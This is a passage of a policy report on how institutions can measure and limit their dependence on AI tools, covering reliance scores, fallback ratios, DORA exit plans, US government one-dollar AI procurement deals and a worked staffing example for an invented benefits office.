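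Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure reliance by estimating how much work a person hands over. Their software records keystrokes and screenshots, then breaks the work into steps. An AI model estimates which steps an average person would have needed without AI. The score is:

offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

Here *n* is the number of steps the person took and *m* is the estimated number without AI. Someone who took 60 steps instead of an estimated 100 would score 0.4.

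The researchers tested the score on 40 freelance developers, expecting those in a hurry to rely on AI more. Half had one hour to build a web application and half had four. The average score was 0.45 in the one-hour group and 0.31 in the four-hour group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Simpler measures, including the share of code that came from AI and the developers' ratings of their own mental effort, did not clearly separate the groups. Developers with less time also rejected the AI's output less often, so a fall in overruling may simply mean that staff are busier.

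The study had only 40 participants, so the measure is promising but not yet established. It measures reliance rather than dependence. Because it compares everyone with an average person, a developer who has forgotten how to program could get the same score as one who could easily finish the job alone. To calculate the score, an employer would have to record everything on its developers' screens, which many of them would reasonably resent.

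### Where to set a threshold

Any threshold is partly a judgement about how much harm people would accept. A fallback ratio of 0.5 might be fine for an office that issues fishing permits but dangerous for an ambulance control room. Research can show what delays would do to patients, but someone still has to decide how much delay is tolerable and how much to spend on preventing it. Shelby's method for ranking AI systems by risk has the same limitation, and its thresholds need calibrating, according to the paper.

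A study by Padmakumar and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They looked for the reliance score at which developers stop understanding their own programs. They asked each developer ten questions about the finished program and chose an average mark of 0.33 out of 1 as the minimum for understanding it. A stricter minimum would have produced a different threshold. Across all 40 developers, those who relied more on AI tended to understand their programs only slightly less, a correlation of −0.145. The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out about 30 per cent of the developers, who had relied on AI fairly heavily and still understood their programs. Leaving out people who don't fit a pattern makes it look stronger. Some of those left out had used AI to learn how to build unfamiliar features, so two people can have the same reliance score when one is learning and the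 other is losing understanding.

Thresholds for whole societies are even less certain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says research is still needed to find the tipping points for gradual disempowerment, and suggests that repeated measurements might detect the process early. Park and colleagues propose watching measures of skill for signs that a threshold is near, though their threshold is still a hypothesis.

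The direction and speed of change may therefore be more useful than the level. Once an institution has chosen a minimum fallback ratio, it can estimate how long it has left:

years left = (current ratio − minimum ratio) / yearly fall

After its first year, the invented office has a ratio of 0.82, down 0.18 from the start. If its minimum is 0.5, it will reach that in about 1.8 years at the same rate of decline. If recruiting and training replacements takes a year, the office has to start recruiting within about ten months, while the ratio is still well above the minimum. Another office whose ratio has stayed at 0.6 for a decade is closer to the minimum but has more time, because its ratio isn't falling.

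Small changes are hard to detect, though. If each estimate of the ratio could be off by 0.05 in either direction, a fall of 0.18 in one year would be clear, but a fall of 0.03 a year could take more than three years to detect.

A trend can also mislead if the sample changes. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that a rising share had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, judgements or actions. Anthropic can't tell why the share rose. Users may have sent in fewer complaints about basic mistakes as its models improved, which would have left troubling personal conversations as a larger part of the sample. An institution testing its own staff can reduce this problem by drawing a random sample of the same kind of work each time.

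## Checkpoints at which someone has to decide

An office can measure its fallback ratio every year and still let it fall if nobody has to act on the number. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why people tend to act late. When a technology is new, they can easily change or drop it, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

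The hypothetical office could easily have refilled its empty posts after the first year, when there was little sign of trouble, but not after the fourth.

Checkpoints partly address Collingridge's dilemma. They make a named person look at new evidence while it is still practical to stop using a technology, though they can't reveal in advance what the technology will do. An institution can hold a checkpoint before it buys a system, on a fixed date, or when a measurement passes a threshold, and a regulator can hold one for a whole sector. Rules of all these kinds already exist, but they cover suppliers more than staff skills.

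### Before adoption: exit plans

The European Union's *DORA regulation* (2022), short for Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers almost every digital service these firms buy, leaving out only traditional analogue telephone lines. Before signing a contract, a firm has to assess whether the service will support a critical or important function and whether the contract would add to its reliance on too few suppliers.

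If the function is critical, the firm also needs an exit strategy. It must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or giving customers a worse service. It must document, test and periodically review the plan, and identify where the work would go. DORA's preamble says contracts should also require the old supplier to keep the service running while the firm moves. If the Pentagon had followed a similar rule, its officials would have had to think about losing Claude before they signed the July 2025 agreement.

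A firm can satisfy DORA without being able to do the work by hand, because its plan may be to move to another supplier. DORA therefore protects firms against losing a supplier more than against losing access to AI altogether.

Exit plans also go out of date. *A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience* suggests that an institution send all its AI requests through its own gateway, which can pass the same request to the supplier's model and to one the institution runs itself. Staff can then compare the answers before they move any work. According to the essay, the institution's own model will be worse at some tasks. Staff would learn how much worse while they still had a choice.

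### On a schedule: expiry dates and drills

If a contract expires instead of renewing automatically, someone who wants the service has to make the case for keeping it, so the dependence doesn't continue through inattention. Rules can expire too, and Mondaq reports that US government guidance on buying language models will do so on 11 December 2027.

But an institution that couldn't manage without the service will renew at almost any price, so the expiry date gives it little choice. Holding a drill a few months before the contract ends would help, because there would still be time to act on the result. The European Union's *RTS on ICT risk management framework* (2024), a technical standard that supplements DORA, requires financial firms to test whether their plans would keep critical functions going. In a comparable drill for AI, the institution would switch it off for an ordinary week and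 count how much work staff finished to the usual standard.

Switching off the official system during the drill may not show managers how well the office works without AI, because staff could turn to chatbots on their own phones. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27 per cent of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation hadn't approved.

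### On a trigger: when a measurement crosses a line

Dependence can also grow between scheduled reviews. The European Union requires financial firms to tell their regulator when a function "has become critical or important". Suppose a bank buys an AI tool to summarise complaints, and two years later can't answer complaints by the legal deadline without it. The bank must now report this, even though the contract hasn't changed. The rule is meant to catch gradual changes that a check before purchase would miss, but it sets no numerical threshold, so it relies on someone at the bank noticing.

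American agencies already have a procedure in which an official takes responsibility for a system. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, an April 2025 memorandum to agencies, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) explains that an AI system that runs as an agency information system needs an authorisation to operate from an appropriate official before anyone uses it. These authorisations mainly cover security, but an agency could extend them to cover dependence. If the fallback ratio dropped below an agreed line, the official who authorised the system would have to review the figure and, within 30 days, either sign again or order a change. The agency would then have a record of who accepted the loss of the fallback, and why.

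A line gives managers a reason to keep the figure just above it. Someone other than the manager should therefore do the measuring.

### Across a sector: registers and critical suppliers

A bank can't see from its own contracts that fifty other banks use the same supplier. DORA requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for digital services, report on new ones at least once a year and hand over the full register if a regulator asks. The European Union has also set up oversight of suppliers that are critical to the financial sector. European supervisors published their first list of these suppliers in November 2025. It named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none whose main business was developing AI models.

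Britain has a similar regime. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as critical, after which financial regulators can set standards for it and investigate it directly. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury had not designated any supplier by 20 October that year, when part of Amazon's cloud failed.

The fault was in software that managed internet addresses for an Amazon database service in northern Virginia, and full recovery took about 15 hours. In Britain, people had trouble using Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website. Designating Amazon would have let regulators ask sooner why British services relied on computers in Virginia, but it would not have prevented the fault.

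An exit plan would have been little use either, because moving a bank to another cloud takes far longer than 15 hours. To keep serving customers during such an outage, a bank needs a second system already running or staff who can work without the main one. Regulators can use a register to see where such backups are missing, but someone still has to pay for them, as the long history of warnings about GPS illustrates.

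### What happened to the one-dollar deals

The US government recently tested expiry dates on a large scale. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, offered each agency ChatGPT for $1 a year under its OneGov programme. ChatGPT had previously cost $191 per user, according to a spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. GSA says the deals had given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools by September 2026, but far fewer may have used them regularly.

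GSA's Laura Stanton said agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy purchase. A cheap trial is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma, because an agency can learn what a tool does before it spends much. But when a tool costs a dollar, nobody has to ask whether it is worth having. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law quoted by FedScoop, warned that the real drawbacks come later, including dependence on the tools and a weaker position in negotiations. Tillipman admitted that having to delete a personal Claude account full of projects would bring tears, and expected people to stay with a tool mostly because switching is a nuisance.

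Vought's memorandum was meant to reduce some of these risks. It tells agencies to include contract terms that make changing suppliers easier, such as the right to move their data and models elsewhere. It also says they should periodically evaluate whether a system is worth its cost and, where practicable, set criteria for giving it up. The memorandum applies to purchases that agencies put out to tender from the end of September 2025, a few weeks after the first one-dollar deals, but it also covers later renewals of existing contracts.

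The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, so it would not have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. It excludes AI inside common commercial products, such as a word processor that suggests text, and AI that a contractor uses without the agency requiring it. It also doesn't call for agencies to keep staff who could do the work without AI.

The promotional prices for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were due to end on 30 September 2026. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that uses the administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence", gives the current terms. Extensions reported by FedScoop's journalists fill in the steps between:

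| Supplier | Promotional price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | A one-month extension, then 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Two extensions, the latest to 28 February 2027 |

Under the new deals, OpenAI and Anthropic charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, with no minimum purchase, so an agency that stops using the model stops paying. But analysts cited in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) say that such costs are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. Google's second extension came two days after the previous one had run out, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

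The expiry dates forced GSA and the suppliers to negotiate again. It is hard to tell whether agencies had lost bargaining power by then, as Tillipman predicted they would. GSA's documents give the size of OpenAI's discount but no price per token, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate how much more than a dollar an agency will pay. Gemini's low price gives an agency an affordable alternative if it has a dispute with OpenAI or Anthropic, but doesn't help an agency that can no longer do the work without AI.

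In its September announcement, GSA promised "continued access to critical AI tools", which agencies had begun using as a trial about a year before. The phrase may be only publicity, but the announcement doesn't mention any test of how agencies would manage without the tools. Bot Mutiny reports that the OpenAI deal does include a review after one year. OpenAI must also give GSA data on use and savings, but the invented office would have done well on both measures every year.

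### What the EU's AI Act requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 will require organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

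These duties should preserve some skill, because people can't sensibly overrule a decision they don't understand. But neither article requires an organisation to keep enough people to do the work after someone stops the system. Article 15 mentions backup plans only as a way of making the AI system itself more robust.

Suppose the invented office decides claims for welfare benefits, which the Act treats as high-risk. Its eight remaining employees could all be competent overseers with the authority to switch the AI off, but without it they could decide only 32 of the day's 100 claims.

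### A checkpoint for the invented office

The office could have adopted a rule at the start. If leaving posts empty would take the fallback ratio below 0.7, the manager would need a signed decision from the director. The rule would use the projected ratio because the office can't quickly replace people once they have gone. The manager's first request would go through because the ratio would still be 0.82. The second would lower it to 0.63, so the director would have to decide.

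The director is better placed to decide than the manager, who gets credit for the savings, or the finance committee, which looks only at next year's workload. Before deciding, the director should see the results of a recent drill, the number of urgent applications, the time needed to recruit and the cost of each post. Suppose a post costs £50,000 a year and 40 of each day's 100 applications are urgent. Staff can decide five cases a day without AI if the office pays for regular practice, and four if it doesn't. The director could then compare three staffing levels:

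| Staff kept | Saved each year | Cases decided per day without AI | Cases waiting after ten working days without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, with regular practice | Nothing | 100 | None |
| 10 | £500,000 | 40 | 600, none of them urgent |
| 8 | £600,000 | 32 | 680, including 80 urgent |

Keeping ten people instead of eight costs £100,000 a year and protects every urgent applicant. The director might therefore let the manager leave more posts empty but refuse to go below ten. The director could also arrange a standby contract with a second AI supplier, though it would help only if that supplier's system was still working.

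The director could also choose eight people and accept the dependence openly. The written decision would state that an outage would leave eight urgent applicants a day waiting, and the office would tell the public so. The decision would also have an end date, and if nobody renewed it by then, the office would have to start recruiting. Without an end date, the smaller staff would become permanent because nobody raised the matter again.

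### Costs, rituals and rivals

The cost of spare capacity depends on what the office tries to protect. As the table shows, a fallback for every application would use up the whole £600,000 saving, while one for urgent applications would use up a sixth of it. Changing how people use AI may also preserve some skill at little cost. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower on later exams taken without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such decline.

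Drills can become a formality, especially if everyone knows the date and nothing happens when the office fails. Office staff could prepare for a familiar test, just as pilots can recognise a simulator exercise from the year before. Managers could make drills more realistic by choosing the day at random and asking an outsider to count the finished work. A drill that no department ever fails is probably too easy. When an office does fail, the matter should go to the director.

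Companies that skip all this will have lower costs than their more careful rivals, at least until something breaks. A rule that covers a whole sector reduces that advantage. DORA binds a bank's competitors in the EU as well as the bank, though it exempts the smallest firms from some duties. A company that keeps a fallback voluntarily has no such protection, and its customers may not pay extra for one they have never needed.

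Some dependence is also worth having. OpenAI says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used its tools for literature reviews that had taken days or months, and produced most initial reports in under 30 minutes. OpenAI has an interest in reporting such successes, but if the reports are good enough, the agency would have little reason to keep a large staff in case it ever had to do the reviews without AI. It could depend on AI for routine reviews and keep a few people in practice in case the AI was down when it needed an answer during an outbreak.
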